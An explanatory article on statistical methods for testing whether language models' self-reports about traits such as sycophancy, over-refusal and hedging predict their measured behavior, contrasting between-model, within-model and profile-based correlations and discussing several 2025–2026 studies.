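# Testing language models' self-knowledge by correlating self-reports with behavior across many models

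## What the design tests and what data it needs

Language models fluently answer questions about themselves, such as how often they make mistakes, whether they flatter people, or what they would do under pressure. Researchers want to know whether these answers describe the particular model that gives them, and so do developers who would like a cheaper substitute for testing. One way to find out is to compare many models. The researcher collects each model's description of itself, measures what the model does, and checks whether differences in the descriptions correlate with differences in behavior.

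The comparison needs many models because one model's self-report can be true without being evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose a model reports that it rarely gives in when a user pushes back on a correct answer, and tests confirm this. The report is evidence of self-knowledge only if a model that often gives in would have reported something else. If every model reports "rarely", the reports will be true for the models that rarely give in, but they can't be used to identify those models.

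In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked a set of models exam questions from 57 subjects, insisted after each reply that a different option was correct, and counted how often each model abandoned a right answer. They also had each model forecast its own rate for each subject. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, forecast 0% every time. In the paper's worked example, it also forecast 0% for "a capable AI assistant". That answer doesn't show whether Llama gives in more or less often than other models.

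### Two tables with the same rows and columns

A self-report is what a model says about its own tendencies or abilities. It can be an answer to a questionnaire. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as hedging and over-refusal, gave each model every item 30 times in fresh conversations, and averaged the scores. A self-report can also be a predicted rate, such as Llama's 0%, or a forced choice in which the model picks which of two situations would make it go wrong more often.

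Researchers check the self-report against a behavioral criterion, which is an independent measure of what the model does. For pushback, the criterion is the share of correct answers the model abandons. For a less clearly defined trait like caution, someone has to judge the model's responses. Contreras collected 100 open-ended responses from each model and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

The data then form two tables. Both have one row per model and one column per trait or situation. The first holds the reports and the second holds the behavior. Contreras's tables have 25 rows and five columns, one for each trait that emerged from the questionnaire (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity). In Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test the columns are school subjects. Here is an invented example with four models and two traits, the two tables side by side, all figures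 in percent:

| Model | Gives in to pushback: reported | Gives in to pushback: measured | Adds disclaimers: reported | Adds disclaimers: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 25 | 60 | 45 | 70 |

A correlation condenses a pair of matching columns into one number between −1 and +1. Write $R_m$ for the report of model $m$, $B_m$ for its measured behavior, and put a bar over a letter for the average across models. The usual formula, Pearson's, is

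$$r = \frac{\sum_m (R_m-\bar R)(B_m-\bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (R_m-\bar R)^2 \; \sum_m (B_m-\bar B)^2}}$$

The numerator grows when a model's report and its behavior deviate from their averages in the same direction, and shrinks when they deviate in opposite directions. For pushback, the example gives r = .76. The models report giving in 15% of the time on average and actually give in 30% of the time, but the formula subtracts both averages, so this shared understatement does not lower r. For disclaimers, r is exactly zero because higher reports do not go with higher rates across the four models, even though models A and C predict their own rates to the percentage point.

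Both the self-reports and the measured behavior need to vary. If every model reports 0%, the correlation is undefined. The same is true if the behavior never varies. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out nine combinations of model and test because the model never did the harmful thing being tested.

The two tables also have to be independent of each other, so only self-reports and behavior collected in separate conversations can support a claim about lasting tendencies. If a model fills in a questionnaire about standing firm and is then tested in the same conversation, its answers are still in its context and it may act to match them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran the same questionnaires and tasks on 11 models, both within one conversation and in separate ones. Stated intentions about yielding to other people's opinions tracked actual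 yielding within one conversation, but the link disappeared when the conversations were separate.

The criterion needs checking too. Contreras counted refusal phrases as an automatic measure of caution, but human raters judged models that used more of these phrases to be less cautious (r = −.42), so he did not interpret the count. Test scores pose a subtler problem, because whether an answer is correct depends on the answer key as well as on the model. Forecasting its own accuracy therefore requires a model to have knowledge of the subject, such as chemistry or law, as well as self-knowledge.

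### The human benchmarks

The design comes from personality psychology. People can answer a questionnaire consistently and still be wrong about themselves, so psychologists give the questionnaire to many people, record what they do, and correlate their answers with their behavior. A typical question, from Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, is whether people who score as introverts spend more time alone.

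Kocielnik and colleagues compare models against two correlations from this literature. Broad traits, such as the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), rarely correlate above about .20 with a specific behavior. An intention stated for one specific behavior correlates with that behavior at about .47. On a broad item, respondents rate themselves as "someone who is cautious". An example of a specific item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is rarely more than about 4% for a broad trait and a specific behavior, but about 22% for a specific intention and the matching behavior.

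The .47 comes from Armitage and Conner (2001), *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, which pooled 185 studies of a theory in which intention is the most direct precursor of behavior. It is the average correlation, weighted by sample size, across 48 tests of intention against later behavior. Newer meta-analyses of narrower fields found similar correlations. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (2025) reports .41 for exercise across 109 results, and *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* (2015) reports .45 for food across 60.

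A correlation of .47 is probably a slightly high bar for models, because many of the pooled studies relied on people's own reports of their behavior as well as their intentions. Using both intention and the person's sense of control over the act as predictors, Armitage and Conner found a correlation of .55 when people reported their own later behavior and .44 when it was observed or taken from records. Researchers studying models nearly always observe the behavior. Since adding a second predictor cannot lower the correlation, intention alone should correlate with observed behavior at .44 or somewhat below.

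The .20 is harder to trace to a meta-analysis, although Kocielnik and colleagues describe it as meta-analytic. The best-known work they cite for it is Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968), a critical review that did not pool results statistically. In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) quotes a passage from the book that gives a range of .20 to .30 for correlations between traits measured by questionnaire and anything measured another way. Mischel called this the "personality coefficient", and later work raised its upper limit to .40. Since .20 is the bottom of Mischel's range, a study that finds .25 for a broad trait in language models falls within the human range, not above it. Such correlations are not negligible, and Funder points out that values of .30 to .40 are enough to get a yes-or-no prediction right 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

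Another reason not to rely on .20 is that trait questionnaires predict behavior noticeably better when psychologists average a person's conduct over many occasions instead of looking at a single act. Model studies routinely average, often over dozens of samples per model, so a fair human benchmark for them would be higher.

The standard explanation for why specific questions predict better is correspondence, meaning that the question matches the behavior in target, action, context and time. Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, report that individual studies support this but that no meta-analysis had yet tested it. Funder describes a drawback of such matching when people are judged. If an observer concludes that someone dominates business meetings because of a tendency to dominate business meetings, the conclusion will predict well but explain nothing.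 Similarly, a question about giving in on chemistry problems may predict very well whether a model gives in on them, but a developer who could measure that directly did not need to ask. Self-reports would be worth having for situations nobody has tested.

### What counts as a subject

Each subject in this design is a row in the two tables, rather than a person as in psychology. Researchers have to decide what counts as a subject, and they have defined it in several ways.

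Contreras used 25 models from 17 developers, four of which supplied the same kind of model in several sizes. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) included checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different stages of training. They tested six open models, each in the raw form that only continues text and again after the training that turns it into an assistant. The assistant versions described themselves as more open and less neurotic, which is a good reason to count the two versions separately even though they share most of their training. Han and colleagues compared self-reports with behavior in only 12 assistant models, eight of which came from two families, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen.

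Blandfort and Pawar's pool has twelve entries but only nine underlying models, because three large models appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning off and once with a little reasoning on. This setting changes how a model behaves. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its record on misuse tests that it refused to answer with reasoning off. An accurate self-report should change along with the behavior, so each pair is a useful test. But the two entries are not independent evidence, so when Blandfort and Pawar predicted one entry's behavior from that of the others, they left out the entry with the same weights.

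Each model counts as one row of data, however many times it is run. Giving one model a questionnaire thirty times measures how steady its answers are, but not whether a different model would answer differently. Contreras weighted his runs so that each model counted once, which left him with 25 subjects rather than several hundred.

The pool of models in such a study depends on what a few companies had released and what the researchers could afford to query. A psychologist who tests 200 students can at least name the larger group they represent, but a pool of models has no such clear population behind it. Many of the models also share training data, recipes or weights, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people would. Swapping a few models can change the result, as Blandfort and Pawar say of their own estimate of how much behavior is specific to one model. However,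 models are far easier to measure than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, or change one setting and hold everything else fixed. Researchers with more money can therefore measure each model more precisely much more easily than they can add new models.

### What a positive result shows

If the data meet these demands and the between-model correlation is clearly positive, the reports carry information about the models that made them. Someone who saw only the reports could rank the models by behavior better than by guessing, and could use that ranking to decide which model to test first or which to keep away from a sensitive task. Testing a single model cannot provide this evidence. Its forecasts may match its behavior across situations merely because it roughly knows the average profile, the mean behavior of the whole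 pool, which it could have learned from text about AI assistants.

A positive correlation would not show where the information in the self-report came from. The model's training text may have included descriptions of it or its predecessors. The model may base its answer on its name and size, since small models make more mistakes. The developer may have trained it both to hedge and to describe itself as careful, so that training causes both the statement and the behavior and neither depends on the other. Kocielnik and colleagues favor this kind of explanation for the correlations that remain when self-reports and behavior are measured in separate conversations. Blandfort and Pawar note that a model with access to a log of its past behavior could also describe itself accurately without introspection. Similarly, people who claim to be punctual may know this through introspection or from colleagues,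 and the correlation with their arrival times would be the same.

How a model arrives at its self-reports matters less to someone who only wants to predict behavior, but it affects how widely the reports apply. If a model only repeats its documentation, its reports won't help predict behavior that the documentation leaves out. The two tables provide no evidence about whether a model has any inner awareness of its tendencies. Kocielnik and colleagues limit their claims to the match between a model's inputs and outputs, and exclude consciousness and moral status.

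## Three correlations that answer different questions

A paper's claim that self-reports do or don't "predict behavior" in language models can rest on any of three correlations. Some researchers correlate self-reports with behavior across models. Others take one model at a time and correlate across situations, or across repeated runs of the same test. The results look alike, but a high value means something different in each case.

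Contreras's comparison of 25 models yields between-model correlations, with one data point per model. This kind of correlation tests whether the self-reports can be used to tell models apart.

A within-model correlation across situations takes all its data points from one model. For example, it can compare one model's forecasts of how often it will give in on each of the 57 exam subjects in Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test with how often it actually did. A high correlation would show that the forecasts distinguish subjects where the model often gives in from those where it rarely does, though they may only reflect the average profile across models.

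A within-model correlation across runs tests whether a model shows more of a behavior in the runs where it reports more of it. The researcher repeats the questionnaire and the task many times under slightly different settings, such as another random seed or another system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). A similar test in people would check whether someone is more irritable on the days when they say they feel irritable. A person could pass this test without knowing that they are more irritable than everyone else.

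| Correlation | One data point | What a high value would show |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | One model | Reports separate models that do more of something from models that do less |
| Within a model, across situations | One situation or value | The model knows where its tendency is strong or weak, or knows the pattern most models share |
| Within a model, across runs | One run under one setting | Report and behavior shift together when the settings change |

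### An example with opposite signs

Here are three invented models, each with three pairs of numbers. In each pair, the first number is the self-report and the second is the measured behavior. The pairs could come from three situations or three runs.

| Model | Pairs (report, behavior) | Average report | Average behavior | Correlation inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7) | 2 | 6 | +1 |
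| B | (4, 3), (5, 4), (6, 5) | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| C | (7, 1), (8, 2), (9, 3) | 8 | 2 | +1 |

Within each model, behavior rises by one point for every one-point rise in the report, so the correlation is exactly +1. The between-model correlation uses only each model's averages. The average reports deviate from their overall mean by −3, 0 and +3, and the average behaviors deviate from theirs by +2, 0 and −2. Pearson's formula gives −12 divided by √(18 × 8), which is −1.

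Suppose the behavior is giving in to pushback. Model A reports doing it the least but does it the most, so a developer who chose A because of its reports would get the worst of the three models. A researcher who averaged the correlations within each model would still report a perfect correlation between self-reports and behavior. The correlations within models don't constrain the correlation across model averages, so the opposite case, with −1 inside every model and +1 across the averages, is just as easy to construct.

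Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, give a hypothetical human case with the same structure. A person who types faster than usual makes more typos. But people who type fast on average tend to be experienced, and they make fewer typos. Similarly, a language model might make more errors and admit more errors on hard subjects, while the most carefully trained models might admit more errors but make fewer.

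Putting all nine pairs into one correlation gives −.71, which describes neither the individual models nor the differences between them.

### Separating the two levels

The standard remedy is to split each report into two parts, the model's average report and the deviation of this particular report from that average, and to give each part its own slope. Write $R_{m,i}$ for the report of model $m$ in situation or run $i$, $B_{m,i}$ for the matching behavior, and $\bar R_m$ for the model's average report. The equation is

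$$B_{m,i} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,(R_{m,i}-\bar R_m) + \beta_B\,\bar R_m + e_{m,i}$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant and $e_{m,i}$ is whatever the two slopes leave unexplained. The within-model slope $\beta_W$ is the change in behavior that goes with a report one point above the model's own average. The between-model slope $\beta_B$ is the difference in behavior between models whose average reports differ by one point. In the example, $\beta_W$ is 1, $\beta_B$ is −2/3 and $\beta_0$ is 22/3, and these three numbers reproduce all nine behaviors exactly.

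A regression on the raw reports gives a single slope, which is −1/2 in this example. Bell, Jones and Fairbrother (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering*, explain that such a slope is a weighted average of the within-model and between-model slopes. Here, nine tenths of the variation in the reports is between models, so the single slope is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2/3) = −1/2. If more of the variation were within models, the single slope could be positive even with the same within-model and between-model slopes.

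The method is named after Mundlak (1978), who wrote *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*. Baltagi and Wansbeek (2025), in *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections*, count his result among the best known in panel-data econometrics, the study of repeated observations on the same units. The version named after him keeps the raw report in the equation and adds the average. Both versions fit the data equally well, but in this one the coefficient on the average is $\beta_B - \beta_W$, or −5/3 in the example. A value of zero means that the two slopes are equal, which can be true even when there is a strong relationship between models.

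Bell and colleagues call this coefficient the contextual effect and illustrate it with schoolchildren. Pupils with better past results rate their own academic ability higher, but if two pupils are equally able, the one in the stronger school rates their own ability lower. Readers of a table of such results therefore have to check which version of the equation the researchers used.

Subtracting a model's average removes its overall level but not any pattern across situations that it shares with other models. Such a pattern is still a problem for studies that compute one correlation per model.

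### Ranking values inside one model

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, computed a separate correlation for each of 24 models, with 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity as the data points. To measure stated preferences, their term for the self-report, they asked each model which of two values should take priority, with no further context. They asked about all 240 ordered pairs in five wordings, or 1,200 questions, and ranked the values by how often each one won.

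The measure of behavior, or revealed preferences, comes from 3,000 dilemmas in a collection by Chiu and colleagues (2025). In a typical dilemma, the tested model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial and has to choose between two actions. A language model had already labeled the values that support each action. Choosing an action counts as a win for its values and a loss for the values behind the other action, and the Elo system, which is also used for chess ratings, converts these wins and losses into a ranking. Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks, measures how closely the two rankings agree. This criterion for behavior is fairly weak, because choosing an action in a written dilemma is still just answering a question.

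Mahajan and colleagues mainly studied what happens when models may decline to choose. When models had to choose both in stating their values and in the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" when stating their values, and dropped those answers before ranking. The correlations rose markedly, from about .2 to about .7 for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

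The rise for Llama came entirely from changes in its self-reports, because its forced choices in the dilemmas were the same in both comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to the neutral options filtering out noise, since a model forced to choose between two values it holds about equally will produce a meaningless preference. The wording may also have contributed. The new questions asked which value should take priority when the two conflict, whereas a sample question from the original protocol asks which is "more important to uphold". If the forced-choice baseline kept the original questions, the comparison changed both the wording and the answer options.

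The collapse is harder to interpret as a failure of self-knowledge. When stating their values, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A rate of 48.2% leaves about 620 decisive answers for ranking 16 values, while a rate of 99%, above which the researchers excluded a model, would leave only 12. Some models were just as neutral in the dilemmas, and variants of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. If a model answers "it depends" both when asked about privacy in the abstract and when privacy is at stake in a dilemma, it has described itself accurately, but the method discards both answers.

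Even a correlation of .7 would reveal little about how Llama differs from other models. The 16 ranks average 8.5 for every model, so ranking removes any difference in overall level. If most models put truthfulness near the top in both their statements and their choices, each will get a high correlation by describing the typical model. The same data could also yield a between-model correlation for each value. For privacy, this would measure whether models that rank it higher in their statements than other models do also favor it more in the dilemmas.

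Mahajan and colleagues make one comparison across models, using the 16 that have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. More capable models had higher correlations when they could give neutral answers about their values but not in the dilemmas (the association was .58). With forced choices throughout, the association was −.2 and not statistically significant. This comparison still measures how well each model agrees with itself. Identical, perfectly consistent models would all score 1, even though no one could tell them apart from their reports.

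In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measure the gap within each model without using a correlation. They asked models about general principles, phrasing each one ten ways, then measured how much the share of choices following a principle changed when the question included a concrete scenario. The average shift was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This measure keeps the difference in level that a correlation discards. But some of the general questions aren't about the model. One is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and a model could answer yes and choose otherwise for itself without contradiction.

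### Repeated runs of one model

Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to know why Han and colleagues had found so little agreement between questionnaires and behavior, and they looked for it across repeated runs. They gave 11 models four tasks:

- In a card game, the model decides in each of 20 rounds how many of 32 cards to flip, with gains for every card and a penalty for hitting a loss card.
- In the sycophancy task, it judges 52 moral dilemmas, each once on its own and once after the user has suggested the opposite answer.
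- In the honesty task, it answers 30 knowledge questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on seeing its answer.
- In the implicit-bias task, it sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" into social groups, which shows how closely its associations follow stereotypes.

For each task, they used three system prompts (one empty and two with a bland sentence), three temperatures, which set how random the output is, and three random seeds, for a total of 27 settings. They used each setting twice, with questions about two different strategies, such as "a loss-averse strategy" and "a gain-seeking strategy" in the card game. Each correlation is therefore based on about 54 runs of one model.

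The main questionnaire followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, the theory of intention and action behind the human benchmark of .47. Its items name the strategy and the task, and they cover the model's attitude to the strategy, its sense of outside pressure and of control, and its intention. The behavior score measures how well the model's behavior fits the named strategy. For comparison, the researchers also used a standard 44-item Big Five inventory, which doesn't mention the task.

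When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the correlations for the Theory of Planned Behavior averaged .25, or .40 without the implicit-bias task. For each of the other three tasks, the highest correlation with any Big Five trait was only .06 or .07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the theory predicts. The table gives the Theory of Planned Behavior averages over the 11 models, in one conversation and in separate ones.

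| Task | Scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

Most of the honesty correlation remained after separation, but it came mainly from three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had values of .86 or more, while seven others were at .15 or below. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) still had a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B fell from .72 to −.14.

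Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the same-conversation average of .40 matches the human benchmark of .47. The comparison is doubtful because the human figure is a correlation across people, while .40 is an average of correlations within single models. The equivalent of the human figure would be a correlation across models.

The 54 runs are also less informative than they appear. In every task except the card game, the data points form two clusters, one for each strategy, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the clusters. A large positive correlation then means roughly that the model more strongly endorsed the strategy that better fit its behavior, which could happen by luck about half the time. The same caution probably applies to separate conversations, where the questionnaire still names the two strategies.

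This may also explain the negative correlation for implicit bias. The models sorted words in nearly the same stereotyped way whichever strategy the questionnaire named, so the same behaviour scores badly against "unbiased categorisation" and well against "fast intuitive categorisation". If a model endorses the unbiased strategy more strongly, as one would expect after safety training, the correlation has to be negative. On this reading, the self-reports are wrong in the same way each time. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compare the result to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it, but the simpler explanation doesn't assume that trying harder leads to doing worse.

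The near-zero results for the Big Five also have a mundane explanation, which is that the scores vary almost at random from run to run. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the inventory under identical settings in another conversation, a model's openness scores from the two occasions correlated at .01, and no trait exceeded .10. Such scores can't predict behavior, however accurate the model's self-knowledge is. The researchers also tried a stronger manipulation, replacing the settings with 30 short character descriptions, such as a retired businessman or a former Olympic discus thrower. Openness scores then correlated at .61 between conversations, but the traits still didn't track behavior. The characters also didn't restore the correlation for sycophancy, which reached only .09 in separate conversations, and the honesty correlation dropped to .38.

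### When the report is still in the conversation

The same-conversation results are hard to interpret because a model may act to match the questionnaire answers in its context. Its report would then match its behavior in that conversation but might not describe how it usually acts. By naming a strategy, the questionnaire may also push both the ratings and the later choices toward that strategy.

The sycophancy task shows how large the effect can be. The models adopted the user's suggestion in about 0% of dilemmas after questions about independent judgment, 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 55% with no questionnaire. An evaluator who ran only the first version would have concluded that the models accurately describe themselves as independent, even though they ordinarily adopted the user's suggestion more than half the time.

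Even a questionnaire that doesn't mention the task can change how models behave on it. After the Big Five inventory, the models gave way in 17% of dilemmas, compared with 55% without it. They also flipped an average of 13.2 cards per round, up from 8.9. Gu and colleagues warn about the same problem in their comparison of principles and choices, and recommend a new session for every prompt.

However, giving a model a self-description does not reliably make it act accordingly. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, told it to follow the order strictly, and had it resolve the dilemmas again. Agreement with the ranking often fell, and it fell consistently for the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values and about 4% with six. A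 short statement about one strategy is probably easier to act on than a list of 16 priorities.

### Why these correlations do not rank models

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation in the same-conversation tests, at .75. Every correlation within a model is calculated after subtracting that model's own averages, which are needed to rank it against other models. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 is more honest or less sycophantic than the other ten models, or that its reports would place it correctly among them.

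Kocielnik and colleagues also ran the within/between decomposition, with both variables standardized so the slopes are roughly comparable to correlations. For intention in the card game, the between-model slope was .24, with a 95% confidence interval from .04 to .43. The slope was .16 for intention in the sycophancy task and .14 for attitude in the honesty task, and both intervals ran from well below zero to above .5. The slope for implicit bias was −.03. Each regression had 594 rows but only 11 models, and the researchers call the between-model test underpowered.

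These slopes don't answer the question a developer would ask, either. The behavior score measures fit to whichever strategy the questionnaire named, and the averages cover both strategies. A slope of .24 in the card game therefore suggests that models with stronger intentions to follow the named strategy follow it somewhat better, but it doesn't show which models take more risks. In separate conversations, the slopes for the card game, sycophancy and implicit bias were all zero to two decimal places. This is probably an artifact, because scoring the same behavior against two opposite strategies and averaging the results gives every model nearly the same score.

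The Big Five results use the raw behavior in three of the four tasks, and there the results differ between the two levels. Across runs of one model, neuroticism had no relation to risk-taking (−.05, where positive means the direction the theory predicts). Across models the slope was .63, meaning that models describing themselves as more neurotic flipped fewer cards. This potentially useful finding may not hold up. It is one of eight combinations of trait and task, the only other significant one (openness and implicit bias, at −.96) went against the theory, and the questionnaire was still in the conversation when the models played.

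Kocielnik and colleagues nevertheless describe self-reports as useful for choosing between models. Their between-model slopes give little support for that, but their design could provide a better test. For each model, one could subtract its intention to play loss-averse from its intention to play gain-seeking, then correlate the difference with the number of cards it flips in separate conversations. This would be a between-model correlation on risk-taking itself, with eleven data points.

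## Telling a model's own profile from the average profile

A model's self-reports can correlate highly with its behavior across traits merely because they reflect the average profile. To test for more specific self-knowledge, researchers have to account for that profile.

The table shows how often each of three invented models adds a caveat, offers further help, gives in to pushback and refuses a harmless request. The average profile across these four traits is 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

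| Model | Behavior | Self-report | Behavior minus average | Self-report minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 50, 40, 20 | 70, 60, 50, 20 | +10, −10, 0, 0 | −10, 0, +10, 0 |
| B | 70, 60, 50, 20 | 80, 70, 30, 20 | −10, 0, +10, 0 | 0, +10, −10, 0 |
| C | 80, 70, 30, 20 | 90, 50, 40, 20 | 0, +10, −10, 0 | +10, −10, 0, 0 |

Each model's self-report correlates at about .89 with its own behavior, even though A's report exactly describes B, B's describes C, and C's describes A. Subtracting the average profile from both behavior and report, as in the last two columns, changes the correlation to −.50 for every model. If each model had instead reported the average profile (80, 60, 40, 20), the raw correlation with its behavior would have been .96.

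The −.50 comes from the size of the pool, though it looks like a systematic error. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so if one model is above the average, others must be below it. When N models deviate equally far from their average, the deviations of two different models correlate at −1/(N−1) on average, which is −.50 for three models and −.04 for 25. Subtracting the average of the other two models instead of the average of all three makes the correlation exactly zero for every model in the example, and neither result is evidence of self-knowledge.

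### The same problem in judging people

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tested how well people judge each other. In a typical study, two people described themselves on a personality questionnaire, and one of them then filled it in again, guessing the other's answers. Researchers scored how close the guesses were and took a good score as a sign of empathy or social sensitivity. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954), the technical report behind Cronbach's better-known 1955 article, showed algebraically that these scores mix four kinds of error.

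Cronbach's judges each rated many people, whereas a model's self-report is about one subject. But the same algebra works for a table in which each of N models reports on itself for K traits. Write $\bar R_m$ for a model's average report, $\bar R_i$ for the average report on trait $i$ and $\bar R$ for the average of the whole table, and likewise for behavior $B$. The mean squared error is then a sum of four components:

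$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{m,i}(R_{m,i}-B_{m,i})^2 = E + D_E + S + D_A$$

| Component | Formula | What the error concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation, $E$ | $(\bar R-\bar B)^2$ | Whether reports are too high or too low overall |
| Differential elevation, $D_E$ | Mean over models of $[(\bar R_m-\bar R)-(\bar B_m-\bar B)]^2$ | Which models do more of everything |
| Stereotype accuracy, $S$ | Mean over traits of $[(\bar R_i-\bar R)-(\bar B_i-\bar B)]^2$ | Which traits are common |
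| Differential accuracy, $D_A$ | Mean over all cells of $(R'_{m,i}-B'_{m,i})^2$ | Where a particular model is unusual |

Here $R'_{m,i}=R_{m,i}-\bar R_m-\bar R_i+\bar R$, and $B'$ is defined the same way. Despite the word "accuracy" in two of the names, a higher value means more error. In the example, the mean squared error is 150, and all of it comes from differential accuracy. The other three components are zero because the models report the average profile and all have the same overall level.

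Knowing what is typical can look like insight into individuals. Cronbach cites an experiment in which judges estimated what proportion of people would pass each item on an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated at .73 with the true proportions, and the poorest judges' at .56. After the experimenters told them how hard a few of the items were, the correlations rose to .77 and .73, so most of the gap had existed because the poorest judges lacked a reference point.

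Cronbach also worked out that a judge minimizes squared error when the spread of the estimates equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between estimates and truth. If a teacher's estimates of pupils' IQs correlate at .40 with the true scores, and the true standard deviation is 16 points, the estimates should have a standard deviation of 6.4. A judge with poor cues therefore does best by treating people as nearly alike. In the earlier example, the mean squared error would have been 50 instead of 150 if every model had recited the average profile.

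A model with weak self-knowledge that tries to forecast its behavior accurately should stay close to the average profile, so a generic-looking self-report doesn't rule out self-knowledge. This favors correlating deviations from the average over measuring error, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the deviations. But if the model rounds its answers to the nearest ten percent, small deviations will disappear.

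Later researchers mostly work with two parts, normativeness and distinctiveness. Normativeness is how closely a profile resembles the average, and distinctiveness is how far it lies above or below the average on each trait. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, put both into one framework with overall similarity. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* argues that profiles are easy to misread unless the two are kept separate.

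For judgments of people, the corresponding terms are normative and distinctive accuracy. The Social Accuracy Model, developed by the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz, estimates both in one regression. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, applied it to 547 students who met one another for two or three minutes each and then rated each other's personality. For language models, the equation becomes

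$$R_{m,i} = \beta_0 + \beta_N\,\bar B_i + \beta_D\,(B_{m,i}-\bar B_i) + e_{m,i}$$

The normative slope $\beta_N$ measures how closely reports follow the average profile, and the distinctive slope $\beta_D$ measures how closely they follow what is unusual about the model that wrote them. In a fit to all twelve cells of the example, $\beta_N$ is 1 and $\beta_D$ is −.50.

Tissera and colleagues note that people's distinctive accuracy is usually lower than their normative accuracy, because distinctive accuracy takes attention and effort and is harder to reach by luck. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* starts from a theory that predicts that people who try to be accurate will gain distinctive accuracy and lose normative accuracy. If the same happened in language models, a model could learn something about itself while the raw correlation between its reports and its behavior fell.

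Researchers must also choose whose average to subtract. In a comparison of couples, *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* subtracts separate averages for men and women, and *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* standardizes scores within four groups defined by sex and age. For language models, one could similarly subtract the average of all models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Reports would then have to capture how a model differs from other reasoning models, which is harder than capturing how reasoning models differ from the rest.

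### Four tests

The simplest test correlates deviations from the average across traits, separately for each model:

$$d_m = \mathrm{corr}_i\,(R_{m,i}-\bar R_i,\; B_{m,i}-\bar B_i)$$

This formula subtracts the average report from the reports and the average behavior from the behavior. The two averages are identical in the example but usually differ in real data, because models share biases. If all models understate their harmful behavior, subtracting the average behavior from the reports would leave that shared understatement in every deviation. Dividing each deviation by the trait's standard deviation also makes sense when some traits vary much more than others, so that one trait doesn't dominate the result.

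A between-model correlation uses the same deviations, one trait at a time. In the example, it is −.50 for each of the three traits that vary. Unlike the correlation across traits, it can also detect when a model correctly reports that it does more of everything than the others.

Simple subtraction assumes that every model follows the average profile at full strength. Suppose a model's behavior is flatter than average, with less difference between its common and rare habits, and the model also happens to prefer middling numbers when it answers. Both sets of deviations will then contain the average profile turned upside down, and they will correlate for that reason alone. A partial correlation avoids this problem by letting a regression estimate how strongly the report and the behavior each follow the average. Let $P_{m,i}$ be the average behavior of the other models, and let each $r$ be a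 correlation across traits for one model:

$$r_{RB\cdot P} = \frac{r_{RB}-r_{RP}\,r_{BP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RP}^2)(1-r_{BP}^2)}}$$

In the example, this gives +.12 for A, 0 for B and −.12 for C, which average to zero. A's report is B's profile, which differs from the average of B and C only in the ways B differs from C. Those differences are almost unrelated to how A differs from both.

Self-advantage avoids removing an average at all. Each report is correlated with every model's behavior, including its author's, which gives the report-by-behavior matrix $M$, where $M_{a,b}$ is the correlation of model $a$'s report with model $b$'s behavior. These are the raw correlations in the example:

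| | A's behavior | B's behavior | C's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's report | .89 | 1.00 | .89 |
| B's report | .88 | .89 | 1.00 |
| C's report | 1.00 | .89 | .88 |

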